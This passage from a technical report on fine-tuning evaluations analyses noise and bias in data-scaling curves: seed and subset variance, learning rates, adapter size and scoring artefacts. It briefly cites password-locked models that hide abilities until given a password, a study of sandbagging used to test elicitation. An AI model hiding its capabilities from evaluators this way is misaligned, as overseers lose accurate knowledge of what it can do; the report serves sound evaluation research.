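- σ_T is the standard deviation between training subsets. Some draws of 16 examples teach more than others.
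- σ_R is the standard deviation between seeds on the same subset.
- σ_Q is the standard deviation between questions, some of which the models get right more often than others.

Adding test questions shrinks only the last term, and adding seeds per subset shrinks only the middle one. Adding subsets shrinks the first two, because each new subset also gets new seeds.

When answers are scored as right or wrong, σ_Q² is at most p(1 − p), where p is the share of correct answers. At 60% correct, this maximum is 0.24, so 500 questions give a standard error of at most √(0.24/500), or 2.2 percentage points. The maximum applies if every run gets the same questions right. If different runs get different questions right, part of this error varies from run to run, is included in σ_R and shrinks as runs are added.

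Averaging over more seeds may not reduce most of the noise from test questions. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) trained models with 400 million parameters to classify prompts as safe or unsafe. The standard error of one run on their 1,709 test questions was about 0.9 points, but in one configuration the standard deviation over 15 seeds was 0.4 points. If each run had missed a different random set of questions, that standard deviation would have been at least 0.9 points. Roughly four-fifths of the question variance must therefore have been common to all 15 runs, and more seeds would not have reduced it.

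The next table applies the formula to an invented case in which 60% of answers are correct, σ_T and σ_R are 1.5 points each, and σ_Q is at its maximum.

| Design | Runs | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| One subset, one seed, 500 questions | 1 | 3.0 |
| One subset, three seeds, 500 questions | 3 | 2.8 |
| Three subsets, one seed each, 500 questions | 3 | 2.5 |
| One subset, one seed, 2,000 questions | 1 | 2.4 |
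| Three subsets, one seed each, 2,000 questions | 3 | 1.6 |

If an evaluator can do three training runs, it is better to draw a new training subset for each than to reuse one subset with new seeds. The evaluator then can't separate subset noise from seed noise, but this matters only for finding out which is larger. Quadrupling the number of test questions helps more here than tripling the runs and requires no extra training, although expert-written questions about dangerous skills may be hard to get.

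### Shared questions and nested subsets

The table covers the height of a single point. A slope depends on the difference between two points, so any error they share cancels out.

Suppose the score rises from 60% to 63% when the training set doubles. If the evaluator tests each model on a different set of 500 questions, the standard error of the difference is 3.1 points. If both models get the same 500 questions, only the questions whose results changed contribute to the difference. If 10% of the questions went from wrong to right and 7% from right to wrong, the standard error is √((0.10 + 0.07 − 0.03²)/500), or 1.8 points. An unusually easy test raises the whole curve but has much less effect on its slope.

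The cancellation is only partial. Even with 1.8 points of error, the 95% interval for the gain runs from about −0.6 to 6.6 points. Some questions respond to training more than others, and another 500 questions would contain a different mix. With enough runs, an evaluator could measure the slope on these 500 questions almost exactly and still be unsure of the slope on new ones. That uncertainty matters when the conclusion is about a skill rather than one particular test.

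Training subsets can overlap too. Kopiczko and colleagues use nested sets, where each larger set contains the smaller ones. An unusually good draw of 16 examples therefore also helps the run on 32, and part of its effect cancels in the difference between the two scores.

In a simple model of nested training subsets, each example has its own effect on the score, and a subset's error is the average of its examples' effects. The errors of nested subsets with D₁ and D₂ examples, where D₁ is the smaller, then have a correlation of √(D₁/D₂). For a doubling, the correlation is 0.71, and the variance that subset choice adds to the score difference is a third of what independent subsets would give. Between 4 and 512 examples, the correlation is only 0.09. Nesting therefore reduces noise in the differences between neighbouring sizes but hardly improves the estimate of the overall slope. Real examples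 interact during training, so these figures are only a rough guide.

Nesting also makes the curve look more reliable than it is. One good set of 16 examples raises the scores at 16, 32 and 64 together, so the curve looks smooth but is too high. Ordinary least-squares fitting assumes independent errors, so it may understate the uncertainty in the slope. A safer design is to draw several independent chains of nested subsets, fit a slope to each chain, and use the spread of those slopes to estimate the error.

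### What three runs can establish

Three runs per point is a common choice, and Greenblatt and colleagues used it for their password-locked models. If three runs have a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard error of their mean is 2/√3, or 1.15 points. For a 95% interval, the evaluator has to multiply this by 4.30, the value from Student's t-distribution with two degrees of freedom, rather than the usual 1.96. The interval is about ±5 points, so an average of 60% is compatible with a true mean between 55% and 65%. Many plots show error bars of one standard error on either side, but with three runs these contain the true mean only 58% of the time.

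The multiplier is so large because the spread is also estimated from the same three runs, and three runs give an imprecise estimate. If scores follow a normal distribution, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation is 0.52 to 6.3 times the measured value. A measured spread of 2 points could come from a true spread of 1 point or of 12. With two runs, the factors are 0.45 and 32.

*AQLoRA* (2026) compares two ways to train adapters on a compressed model. After three runs of each, one method looked far less reproducible than the other, with a variance ratio of 71 that was nominally significant (p = 0.03). The ratio fell to 1.9 after a fourth run of each and to 1.2 after six.

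Poor estimates of spread also make sensible checks unreliable. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (2026) counts a step on a data-scaling curve as real only if it exceeds twice the standard deviation between seeds at the smaller size. Going from 20% to 35% of the data gained 2.9 points and failed this test because the standard deviation was 1.59, while the smaller gain of 2.2 points from 50% to 75% passed because the standard deviation was 0.73. Each standard deviation comes from only two seeds, so another pair could easily have reversed either result. The seeds also shared the same training rows, so the comparison does not include variation from the choice of subset.

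An evaluator can narrow the interval around each point without more runs by pooling the standard deviation across all sizes on the curve. With three runs at each of eight sizes, the pooled estimate has 16 degrees of freedom, and the interval shrinks from ±5 to about ±2.4 points if the pooled standard deviation is again 2 points. Pooling assumes that the spread is the same at every size, but measured spreads differ between sizes.

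### Failed runs and two-peaked scores

The best-known early measurement of seed noise used BERT, an older language model that researchers usually fine-tuned to classify text. In *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned its 340-million-parameter version 2,100 times across four tasks, varying only the seed for the starting values of the new final layer and the seed for the order of the examples. They ran every combination of 25 values of each seed on three tasks and 15 values of each on the fourth. Every run on a task used the full training set, so the spread in results does not include variation from the choice of training subset.

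| Task | Training examples | Spread over all runs (points) | Spread with one of the two seeds fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE: does one sentence follow from another? | 2,500 | 6.9 | 6.6 to 6.7 |
| MRPC: do two sentences mean the same? | 3,700 | 6.1 | 5.8 to 5.9 |
| CoLA: is the sentence grammatical? | 8,600 | 10.1 | 9.0 to 9.5 |
| SST: is the film review positive? | 67,000 | 0.28 | 0.24 to 0.28 |

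(The CoLA figures are for a correlation coefficient multiplied by 100, and the MRPC figures for an average of accuracy and a related measure.)

Dodge and colleagues conclude that starting weights and example order contribute about equally to the spread in results. The table suggests that most of this spread came from particular combinations of the two. If they had contributed separately, fixing one would have removed about half of the variance, but on most tasks it removed much less.

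On the three smaller datasets, some runs failed and scored close to what a model would get by always giving the most frequent label. On RTE and MRPC, the scores therefore formed two peaks, one for the failed runs and one for the rest. A standard deviation describes such scores badly. Suppose one run in five fails and scores 50%, while the others score about 70%. The mean is 66%, which hardly any run comes near, and the standard deviation is 8 points. Three runs have a 51% chance of including no failure, in which case the evaluator sees a small spread and no sign of the lower peak. The t-interval assumes a single peak, so it does not account for such failures.

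Failed runs can also change the shape of the curve. If a fifth of the runs fail at small training sizes and none at large ones, the mean score rises by 4 points even though the successful runs have not improved.

Newer models can behave the same way when trained on noisy labels. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) fine-tuned Llama-2 on data with 40% of the labels flipped. Results varied so widely across four seeds that the paper concluded the seed alone could determine whether the model collapsed.

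### Spreads measured on current models

*Efficiently Estimating Data Efficiency for Language Model Fine-tuning* (Je and Raffel, 2025) has the most useful recent figures by training size. Je and Raffel fine-tuned all the weights of the open model Llama 3.1 8B on 30 tasks at seven training sizes, then repeated everything with two more seeds. Each new seed drew new training examples, so the differences between runs include the effect of the choice of subset. Each task had a fixed test set of up to 5,000 questions. The last column gives the median gap, over the 30 tasks, between the original run and each repeat.

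| Training examples | Median accuracy under the three seeds (%) | Median gap to the original run (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 67.0 to 72.8 | 2.8 and 2.8 |
| 100 | 70.2 to 74.7 | 2.4 and 3.2 |
| 200 | 77.1 to 78.4 | 2.3 and 2.0 |
| 500 | 81.6 to 81.8 | 2.8 and 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 87.2 to 88.9 | 1.6 and 1.4 |
| 2,500 | 91.6 to 92.3 | 1.4 and 1.1 |
| 5,000 | 92.7 to 93.7 | 1.0 and 0.9 |

For normally distributed scores, the median gap between two runs is about 0.95 standard deviations. The standard deviation across runs was therefore roughly 3 points at 50 examples and 1 point at 5,000. Between 2,500 and 5,000 examples, median accuracy rose by 0.9 to 1.4 points, about as much as two runs on the same task typically differed.

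Several details complicate the downward trend. Scores close to 100% have less room to vary. Je and Raffel also chose when to stop each run by its loss on a validation set at most a fifth the size of the training set. For 50 training examples, that means at most ten validation examples, which probably adds noise. The gap was already 2.6 points at zero examples, with no training, so the seed must have affected the testing as well, and some of the gap at small sizes may come from testing.

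Other measurements support a link between seed noise and training size, but differences between tasks make it less clear. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports variances over five seeds that correspond to standard deviations of 0.3 points on QQP, which has a large dataset, and 4.3 points on RTE, where BERT had also been unstable.

The training method matters at least as much. *How Small Can You Go?* (2026) trained a 60-million-parameter model to write database queries, with three seeds per configuration. The standard deviation was 0.8 points when training changed all the weights and 6.3 points with the smallest adapter. Alderete and colleagues found standard deviations between 0.4 and 2.0 points for eight configurations, each trained on the same 29,095 examples with 9 or 15 seeds. For one adapter configuration, the standard deviation fell from 2.0 to 0.65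 points when they lowered the learning rate to a value chosen on separate validation data.

Larger models do not necessarily vary less between seeds. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), three adapter runs on a 35-billion-parameter model, identical except for the seed, differed by up to 7.7 points in accuracy (a standard deviation of about 4 points). This gap was larger than the effect of any change to the data or training recipe in the study. The share of answers missing the required final line ranged from 3% to 41% across the same runs and varied with accuracy, so some of the variation in accuracy may reflect answer format rather than reasoning.

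Because these results differ so much, an evaluator has to measure the spread with the model, training size and settings in question, rather than take it from someone else's experiment.

### Seeds that vary less than they seem to

A reported spread covers only what changed between the runs, which can be less than the experimenters intended. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough*, trained part of LLaVA-1.5, a model that takes images as well as text, on 665,000 examples with three seeds. The seed set the starting weights and other random choices inside the model, but a configuration error kept it from reaching the component that shuffles the training data, so all three runs saw the examples in the same order. Liu and Wu call their standard deviations, 0.1 to 0.7 points on six accuracy tests, a lower bound on the full spread.

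They expect only a modest increase once the order varies too. The BERT results make this plausible, since fixing one of the two seeds reduced the spread only slightly. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, found something similar in the initial training of language models. Combining several models' predictions helps because the models make different errors, and varying either the data order or the starting weights alone gave most of this benefit. However, neither study used a model like LLaVA. All three of Liu and Wu's runs used the same full dataset, so their spread also excludes variation from the choice of subset.

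In *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (2026), every seed for one method started from the same model, which had already been through two stages of training. The appendix states that the spread across these seeds does not cover the full training process. The researchers trained two other methods separately with each seed, and the standard deviation in accuracy was 0.1 points over three seeds for one and 1.6 points over four seeds for the other.

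Fixing the seed does not make runs identical either. In *AQLoRA*, the standard deviation was 0.24 points across three runs with the same seed and 0.25 points across six runs with different seeds. The training software did not force the graphics processor to calculate in an exactly repeatable way. The 0.24 figure is a rough estimate because it comes from only three runs, but Alderete and colleagues also report that their training was not exactly reproducible at a fixed seed.

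### Mean, median or best run

To plot a curve, the evaluator has to summarize the runs at each size as one number. The mean estimates the expected score that defines the true curve, and it is the most efficient estimate when scores are normally distributed. The median is more robust to failed runs. In the example where one run in five fails, the median of three runs is a failed run's score about 10% of the time, whereas at least one failure lowers the mean 49% of the time. Without failures, the median of three has a standard error about 16% larger than the mean's. Reporting the number of failed runs separately preserves information that either summary would lose.

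Testers who want to measure the most a model can do have a reason to prefer the best run over the mean. A failed run is weak evidence of the model's limits, and someone who wants to misuse the model can also train it several times and keep the version that works best. If the testers stand in for such people, as in Redwood Research's argument, the mean would understate the risk.

The expected best score, however, rises with the number of runs. For normally distributed scores, it lies 0.85 standard deviations above the mean with three runs, 1.5 with ten and 2.5 with a hundred. Dodge and colleagues found that it was still rising at the end of their hundreds of runs. Their best BERT run reached 77.3% on RTE, while earlier papers had reported about 70% for the same model. On MRPC, with enough compute for 20 full runs, they got the best results by starting 41 runs and continuing only the 11 most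 promising after 30% of the training. A best score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the number of runs, including abandoned ones.

Part of the best run's lead is luck with the test questions. The RTE validation set had 277 questions, so a single score near 70% had a standard error of almost 3 points, and the best of 625 runs came first partly because it happened to do well on those questions. Alderete and colleagues calculated that choosing the best learning rate on the test questions could by itself produce a gain of about one point, and they used separate questions to choose it. Evaluators can likewise pick the best seed on one set of questions and report its score on another. This removes the gain from lucky questions but keeps the real advantage of having several models to choose from.

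The best run at each training size is a poor guide to a curve's shape, even when every size has the same number of runs. Scores usually vary more at small training sizes, so taking the best run raises that end of the curve more. With a standard deviation of 3 points at 50 examples and 1 point at 5,000, roughly as in Je and Raffel's data, the best of ten runs is on average 4.6 points above the mean at 50 examples and 1.5 points above it at 5,000. This reduces the curve's rise by 3.1 points over 6.6 doublings, or almost half a point per doubling, and makes the curve look closer to a plateau. An uneven number of runs, such as ten at 50 examples and only one at 5,000, adds to the distortion. An evaluator who needs both the slope and the height of the curve can judge the slope from the means and use the best run only for the height.

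## How training settings and scoring produce false plateaus and slopes

Seeds, training subsets and test questions add noise, which raises some scores and lowers others, and averages out as the evaluator adds runs, subsets and questions. A learning rate that suits large training sets better than small ones adds bias. It lowers the small-set scores in every run, so adding runs makes the estimated curve more precise but doesn't correct it.

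A bias that is the same at every training size shifts the whole curve up or down without changing its slope, but a bias that varies with size can change the slope. Suppose a poor setting lowers the score by seven points at 4 examples and has no effect at 512. Over those seven doublings, the measured slope is too steep by one point per doubling. If the setting instead has no effect at 4 examples and lowers the score by seven points at 512, the slope is too shallow by the same amount. When the evaluator's margin is one point per doubling, either error can be enough to reverse the conclusion.

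### One learning rate for every size

A badly chosen learning rate can lower accuracy more than any other common setting. Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, fine-tuned the small open model Gemma-3-1B on mathematics with an adapter, using twelve learning rates and three runs at each. With 64 examples per update, accuracy was 6.9% at the lowest rate, 20.5% at the best and 0% at the highest. The standard deviation across runs stayed below one point at every rate, so error bars would not have revealed a bad choice. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) reports a similar effect on GLUE, a collection of language tests, where the average score rose from 55 to 80 as the learning rate increased to 0.0001.

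These figures show how much a bad rate costs, but the curve bends only if the best rate changes with the number of examples. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* gives a reason to expect that for adapters. LoRA replaces a weight matrix W with

W′ = W + (α/r) × B × A

Here A and B are thin matrices that training can change, the rank r sets how thin they are, and α is a constant. B starts at zero, so changes to A have no effect at first. As B grows, the same learning rate produces larger changes in the model's output. Short runs end before B has grown much, so they need a higher learning rate. Thinking Machines Lab found that the best rate for adapters was about 10 times that for full fine-tuning. For runs of under about 100 updates, the company suggests a factor of 15, based on evidence it calls anecdotal.

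Small training sets usually get the shortest runs, so a learning rate tuned on the largest set would be too low for them and make the curve too steep. Tuning on the smallest set would instead make the rate too high for the large sets and flatten the curve.

O'Neill and colleagues provide some counter-evidence. In their experiments, using a single adapter learning rate of 0.001 raised loss by less than 0.01 nats per token compared with tuning the rate separately for each combination of model, dataset and batch size. (A nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural, and 0.01 nats corresponds to a 1% change in the probability of each token.) But all of their runs used 5,000 examples, so the result is only weak evidence about runs with 4 to 512 examples.

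To check for this bias, the evaluator can try learning rates three times lower and three times higher at both the smallest and the largest size. If a different rate clearly helps at only one end, the common rate has bent the curve. Three rates may be enough to estimate the best achievable loss. In *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026), parabolas fitted to three of the eight learning rates gave a best loss within about 0.14% of the value from all eight, although the estimated best rate was off by 4 to 8%. Those parabolas fitted almost perfectly, but fine-tuning scores are noisier and can collapse suddenly at high rates. At three times the rate that O'Neill and colleagues recommend, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model failed to improve on its loss before fine-tuning in 16 runs.

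### Passes and updates

If an evaluator makes three passes over every training set, with eight examples per update, the run on 16 examples gets 6 updates and the run on 512 gets 192. Six updates may be too few to bring out even a skill the model already has, in which case the curve starts too low and climbs too steeply.

Giving every run 192 updates creates a different problem, because the model now sees each of the 16 examples 96 times. If so much repetition harms the model, the small-set scores are again too low. If it helps, they rise towards the large-set scores and the curve flattens. Kopiczko and colleagues observed both effects when they gave every run 51,200 updates of one example each:

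| Distinct examples | Passes | Olmo3-7B, average accuracy (%) | Qwen3-4B, average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 128 | 38.4 | 12.4 |
| 800 | 64 | 38.9 | 18.7 |
| 1,600 | 32 | 38.8 | 22.9 |
| 3,200 | 16 | 38.5 | 25.7 |
| 6,400 | 8 | 36.5 | 29.1 |
| 12,800 | 4 | 27.6 | 21.8 |
| 25,600 | 2 | 22.6 | 16.2 |
| 51,200 | 1 | 17.2 | 8.4 |

Between 400 and 3,200 examples, Olmo3-7B plateaus, while Qwen3-4B gains more than four points each time the number of examples doubles. An evaluator who saw only this range might conclude that fine-tuning had elicited the skill in Olmo3-7B and taught it to Qwen3-4B. A likelier explanation is that Qwen3-4B, the smaller model, tolerates less repetition, since it had already memorised its training set after 16 passes. The learning rate does not explain the fall at the right-hand end, because Kopiczko and colleagues had tuned it on the largest set.

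Training accuracy, the share of tokens in the training answers that the model predicts correctly, helps show whether a model has trained enough. Kopiczko and colleagues found that test scores stopped improving at about the point where training accuracy reached 100%. For Olmo3-7B it was only 76% after one pass over 51,200 examples, a sign that the model needed more training on that set. But high training accuracy does not rule out too much repetition. Qwen3-4B's training accuracy stayed close to 100% while its test score fell from 25.7% to 12.4%. To detect excess repetition, the evaluator has to halve and double the number of passes at both ends of the curve.

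Commercial fine-tuning services may change these settings automatically. In some experiments for *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) imitated the defaults of OpenAI's service as of August 2024. Under those defaults, a run on 2,048 examples makes three passes with two examples per update, for 3,072 updates. A run on 4,096 examples makes two passes with eight examples per update, for only 1,024 updates. A curve could easily level off at that point for reasons unrelated to the data, so evaluators should record the number of updates for every run.

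### Early stopping with uncounted examples

Many evaluators stop a run when its score on a separate validation set no longer improves. The validation examples also need correct answers and influence the final model, but the example count on the horizontal axis often excludes them.

If runs on 16 and 512 training examples share a validation set of 100, the range is five doublings when only training examples are counted, but 2.4 doublings (from 116 to 612) when all labelled examples are. A 10-point rise is then 2 points per doubling on the first count and 4.2 on the second. Leaving out the validation set flattens the curve because it makes the small training sets look more productive than they are. The 4.2 figure probably overcorrects, because a validation example affects the model much less than a training example does.

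Mallen and Belrose count both training and validation examples towards their labelling budget. This is fairer, but at small sizes a run with only a handful of validation examples can easily stop at the wrong moment and score lower. They consider their method unsuitable for fewer than about a dozen examples in total. Evaluators can test for both effects by repeating the smallest runs without a validation set, using the number of updates they chose on another task.

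### Adapters that are too small

An adapter has a limited number of weights, so it can hold only a limited amount of information. If the larger training sets contain more than that, the curve flattens at the right-hand end even though the full model could have learned more.

Thinking Machines Lab trained adapters with ranks from 1 to 512 on two large datasets, making one pass through each. With full fine-tuning and high-rank adapters, the loss fell by about the same amount every time the number of updates doubled. Low-rank adapters followed this line at first, then fell behind, sooner at lower ranks. Their loss kept falling, but more slowly, so their curves flatten gradually instead of reaching a fixed floor. These are training curves, each showing the lowest loss at every step across runs with several learning rates. They resemble data-scaling curves more than most training curves do, because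 each update used new examples and the learning rate stayed constant within a run. Baseten (2025), where O'Neill and colleagues work, compared training-set sizes directly on a task of writing clinical notes. Adapters of ranks 1 and 4 fell behind full fine-tuning at 30,000 examples, and those of rank 8 and above kept up at every size.

In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) measured how many bits an adapter can store. They trained adapters to memorise random token sequences, which contain no patterns to generalise from, so any improvement in prediction must come from stored information. Adapters held 2 to 3.4 bits per trainable weight on a very small model, and rank-1 adapters held 2 to 2.5 bits per trainable weight on two larger models.

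This gives a rough estimate of when capacity matters. According to Thinking Machines Lab, a rank-1 adapter on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has about 3 million weights, and typical training text contains around one bit per token. At 2 to 2.5 bits per weight, the adapter can hold 6 to 7.5 million bits. A training set of 512 examples with 300 answer tokens each contains about 154,000 bits, or 2 to 3% of that capacity. A set about as large as Baseten's, with 30,000 examples of 1,000 answer tokens each, contains 30 million bits, several times the limit. Most small evaluations are therefore unlikely to fill even a rank-1 adapter. The estimate is crude because learning a general skill takes less storage than memorising the examples, but short runs also use less of an adapter's capacity than the very long runs that Tan and colleagues needed to approach the limit.

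How well an adapter learns depends on where it is placed as well as its size. On a 0.5-billion-parameter model, Tan and colleagues found that an adapter on the attention layers, which carry information between tokens, stored 0.53 bits per weight, while one of similar size on the MLP layers, which process each token separately, stored 2.27. Thinking Machines Lab likewise found that attention-only adapters learned worse than MLP adapters with the same number of weights, even on small datasets.

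Small adapters are especially likely to mislead an evaluator about whether training elicited a skill or taught it. *Bits That Count* reports that limits on how much predictive information a given number of weights can absorb reliably predict when adapters will do worse than full fine-tuning. Teaching requires far more information than elicitation, so a small adapter will hold back a taught skill first. It can flatten the climb that the evaluator would have recognized as a sign of teaching, while barely changing an elicited skill's curve.

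To test whether an adapter is too small, researchers can quadruple its rank at the largest training size, with the adapter on all layers. The original adapter was too small if the score rises there but a similar change at a small size has no effect. O'Neill and colleagues found little benefit beyond rank 64 at 5,000 examples, where adapters achieved a median of 98% of the improvement from full fine-tuning. But Zhang and colleagues fitted lower data exponents for adapters than for full fine-tuning.

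A larger adapter may also need a different learning rate. In image-generation experiments, *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) found that the best learning rate halved for each fourfold increase in rank. With the α/r factor in the formula above, Thinking Machines Lab found that the best rate changed by less than a factor of two between ranks 4 and 512. An evaluator who doesn't retune the learning rate could train the larger adapter badly and wrongly conclude that the smaller one was big enough.

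### More tuning at some sizes than at others

Large runs cost more, so evaluators are tempted to try fewer settings at large sizes. Suppose the settings make no real difference and scores vary between trials with a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of eight trials is on average about 2.8 points above the mean, and the best of two is 1.1 points above it. If the evaluator keeps the best score from eight settings at 256 examples and from two at 512, the measured gain over that doubling is on average 1.7 points too low, which could hide a real gain of the same size. With eight trials at 4 examples and one at 512, the average slope is 0.4 points per doubling too low.

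If the settings do matter, an evaluator who tries only two is also more likely to miss a good one, which flattens the curve further. Rerunning the best setting with new seeds and discarding its original score removes the part of its lead that came from luck. Rerunning does not make up for settings the evaluator never tried, so every dataset size should get the same number of trials over an equally wide range.

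Comparisons between adapter methods can mislead when the learning rate isn't tuned for each method. Lee and colleagues reviewed 64 papers on new adapter methods and found that 46 used a fixed learning rate. Some had reported gains of 10% or more over ordinary LoRA. When they tuned the learning rate separately for ordinary LoRA and nine of its variants, the best scores were within one or two points of each other. On Gemma-3-1B with 64 examples per update, the variant PiSSA was four points ahead at a learning rate of 0.00011 and four points behind at 0.0011. The same reversal could occur between two training-set sizes that have different best learning rates.

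Evaluators can tune training settings at every dataset size or use one recipe throughout. A curve tuned at every size estimates what a developer with D examples and a certain tuning budget could achieve. This is the relevant quantity for risk, and a plateau in it means that more data would not help such a developer much. A curve from one recipe shows the effect of more data under that recipe. It takes fewer training runs and is easier to reproduce, but a plateau may disappear with a larger adapter or another learning rate, and a slope may appear because the small datasets needed more updates.

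Donoway and colleagues give similar advice for their information measure, which also depends on the training procedure. They recommend keeping the procedure fixed or varying it openly as part of the experiment. For a data-scaling curve, a reasonable compromise is to put equal effort into tuning at the smallest, middle and largest dataset sizes. If the same recipe comes close to the best score at all three, the evaluator can use it for the whole curve. If it doesn't, the evaluator has to tune at every size before making claims about what a developer could achieve.

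### Weak demonstrations and wrong answer keys

Weak training data can limit a model's performance whatever the training settings. Weak demonstrations held Greenblatt and colleagues' password-locked models well below their known ability, and Kopiczko and colleagues show that weak data can also flatten a slope. In their experiment, training on mathematics solutions written by an 8-billion-parameter teacher model produced a gain of 9.4 points between 400 and 1,600 examples. With a weaker teacher of 0.6 billion parameters and the same 16 passes through the data, the average score rose only from 20.6% to 20.8%. An evaluator who had only the weaker teacher's data would have seen a plateau caused by the demonstrations.

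It is hard to tell from the demonstrations alone whether they are good enough. In another experiment, Kopiczko and colleagues trained one model on solutions with wrong final answers and another on solutions with correct ones. After 16 passes over 400 examples, the model trained on wrong answers scored higher on two of the three tests and about a point lower on the third. The teacher may have failed mainly on harder problems, whose solutions were more instructive even when the final answer was wrong. The most direct check is therefore to choose a dataset size on the plateau, replace the demonstrations with better ones, and see whether the score rises.

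Wrong answer keys in the test set a ceiling of their own. Suppose a share w of the keys is wrong, the errors are unrelated to difficulty, and no wrong answer happens to match a wrong key. A model with true accuracy a then scores

S = a × (1 − w)

If 5% of the answers in the key are wrong, even a perfect model scores 95%. A true rise from 90% to 98% appears as a rise from 85.5% to 93.1%, so the measured slope is only 5% too low. On yes-or-no questions, where a wrong answer always matches a wrong key, the slope is 10% too low. Errors spread evenly across the questions cannot create a plateau in the middle of the scale, but they can make a perfect model look as if it had stopped improving short of 100%. The distortion is greater if the errors are concentrated in the hardest questions, because late gains come mostly from those.

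Mallen and Belrose did not compare methods for eliciting knowledge that is more than 99% accurate, because their benchmarks were not reliable enough. When a curve flattens near the top of the scale, an expert can recheck the questions that every run with a large training set got wrong. There are usually few of these questions, and they are the most likely to have incorrect answer keys.

### Learning the answer format

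A model can solve a problem and still get no credit because its answer omits a required phrase or never finishes. The measured score is the share of answers the grader can parse multiplied by the accuracy among those answers. If that accuracy stays at 50% while fine-tuning on 16 examples raises the parseable share from 40% to 98%, the score jumps from 20% to 49% and then stays almost flat, although the model's ability to solve the problems has not changed.

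Evaluators associate this shape with an elicited skill. Donoway and colleagues describe the same effect in a toy model, where a format is simple and quick to learn but the skill takes more data. They recommend scoring only the answer tokens, or converting all answers to a standard form before scoring.

Models can also take a long time to learn the answer format. In experiments by Kopiczko and colleagues, models trained for a single pass finished 24% of their answers within the length limit, while models trained for 32 passes finished close to 89%. Part of the apparent benefit of repetition was that more answers finished within the limit.

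A new output layer can have a similar effect. Mallen and Belrose gave their Llama models a randomly initialised layer for yes-or-no decisions. The models had to learn to use this layer even if they already knew the answers. On questions from MMLU, 256 or even 1,024 good examples did not reliably bring out the 8-billion-parameter model's knowledge. GPT-4o-mini, which kept its original output layer, reached 92% after 10 examples, the minimum OpenAI's service allowed. Mallen and Belrose list the output layer as one possible reason for the difference, along with model size and earlier training. If the new layer did contribute, it made an elicited skill look more like a taught one.

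The evaluator can separate format from skill by plotting the share of readable answers at each training size. Putting a few worked examples in the untrained model's prompt also helps, because the curve then starts from a model that has been shown the answer format. When Mallen and Belrose added two examples to the prompt during fine-tuning, accuracy rose by up to five points at the same labelling budget. It made little difference whether the two examples were labelled correctly, which suggests that they mainly showed the model what kind of task it was.

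### All-or-nothing scoring

Some tests give credit only if every part of an answer is right. If an answer has k tokens and the model gets each one right independently with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^k. For ten tokens, this is 35% when p is 90%, 60% when p is 95% and 90% when p is 99%. Raising token accuracy by one point adds about 4 points to the score when p is 90% and about 9 points when p is 99%.

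The next table assumes a smooth improvement in which the token error rate halves with every fourfold increase in training data.

| Training examples | Tokens right (%) | 10-token answers fully right (%) | 100-token answers fully right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 80.0 | 10.7 | 0.0 |
| 64 | 90.0 | 34.9 | 0.0 |
| 256 | 95.0 | 59.9 | 0.6 |
| 1,024 | 97.5 | 77.6 | 8.0 |
| 4,096 | 98.8 | 88.2 | 28.4 |

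The same progress looks like steadily diminishing returns in the second column, a steep climb in the third, and a long plateau followed by a sudden rise in the last. An evaluator who stopped at 256 examples and scored 100-token answers would conclude that training had barely improved the model. These numbers only illustrate the effect, because real errors are not independent and most tasks accept more than one wording. The simplest way to check for this effect is to give partial credit for intermediate steps.

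Scoring rules can create a false plateau. Many tests count a question as solved if any one of several attempts succeeds. With 16 attempts per question and a 5% chance of success on each, a model solves 56% of questions. At 20% it solves 97%, and at 50% it solves practically all of them. The score therefore levels off while single-attempt accuracy is still rising quickly. Plotting both measures shows that the model is still improving.

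### Plotting loss beside accuracy

Loss can show progress that all-or-nothing scoring misses, because it depends on the probability of every token in the reference answer. If accuracy stays near zero while the loss on the answer tokens falls with each doubling of the training data, the flat accuracy curve is probably a product of the scoring. If accuracy jumps after a few examples and only the loss on the formatting tokens has dropped, the model has probably learned the format. A plateau in both accuracy and answer-token loss is much better evidence than flat accuracy alone that more examples have stopped helping under that training recipe.

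Loss averaged over a whole solution can hide an improvement in the final answer. Suppose only the last five tokens of a 200-token solution give the answer. If the loss on those five falls from 0.5 to 0.25 nats per token and nothing else changes, the average falls by only about 0.006 nats. O'Neill and colleagues treat differences of up to 0.01 nats as negligible when choosing a learning rate, but the smaller drop in this example could reflect substantially better answers.

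Loss and accuracy can also move in opposite directions. Kopiczko and colleagues saw held-out loss rise with repetition while test accuracy improved. This can happen when a heavily trained model becomes overconfident in its own wording and gives a low probability to a reference solution that is phrased differently, even if it reaches the same answer. Loss can also fall because the model gets better at imitating the style of the demonstrations, even though it solves no more problems than before.

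O'Neill and colleagues measured how well loss predicts answer quality on their four commercial tasks. Among runs with the same model, dataset and recipe, the rank correlation between loss and judged quality ranged from −0.38 to −0.88, where −1 would mean that lower loss always went with better answers. The relationship did not hold across model families. Loss is therefore most useful for checking an accuracy curve from one model and one recipe, though the weaker correlations suggest that the two can often disagree even then. If the loss and accuracy curves disagree and the evaluator has ruled out problems with format and scoring, accuracy is the better guide to what the model can do.

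## How many runs it takes to tell a plateau from a steady slope

Even with sound training settings and fair scoring, results are noisy, and more runs reduce most of that noise. Showing that a curve has stopped rising usually takes more runs than showing that it is still rising. Both claims are much harder to support over the last few training sizes, where evaluators look for plateaus, than over the whole curve.

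### What each claim requires

Suppose the evaluator fits a straight line to the scores, with x = log₂ D on the horizontal axis. The steepness of that line is the slope per doubling. With r independent runs at every size, its standard error is

SE = s / √(r × Sxx)

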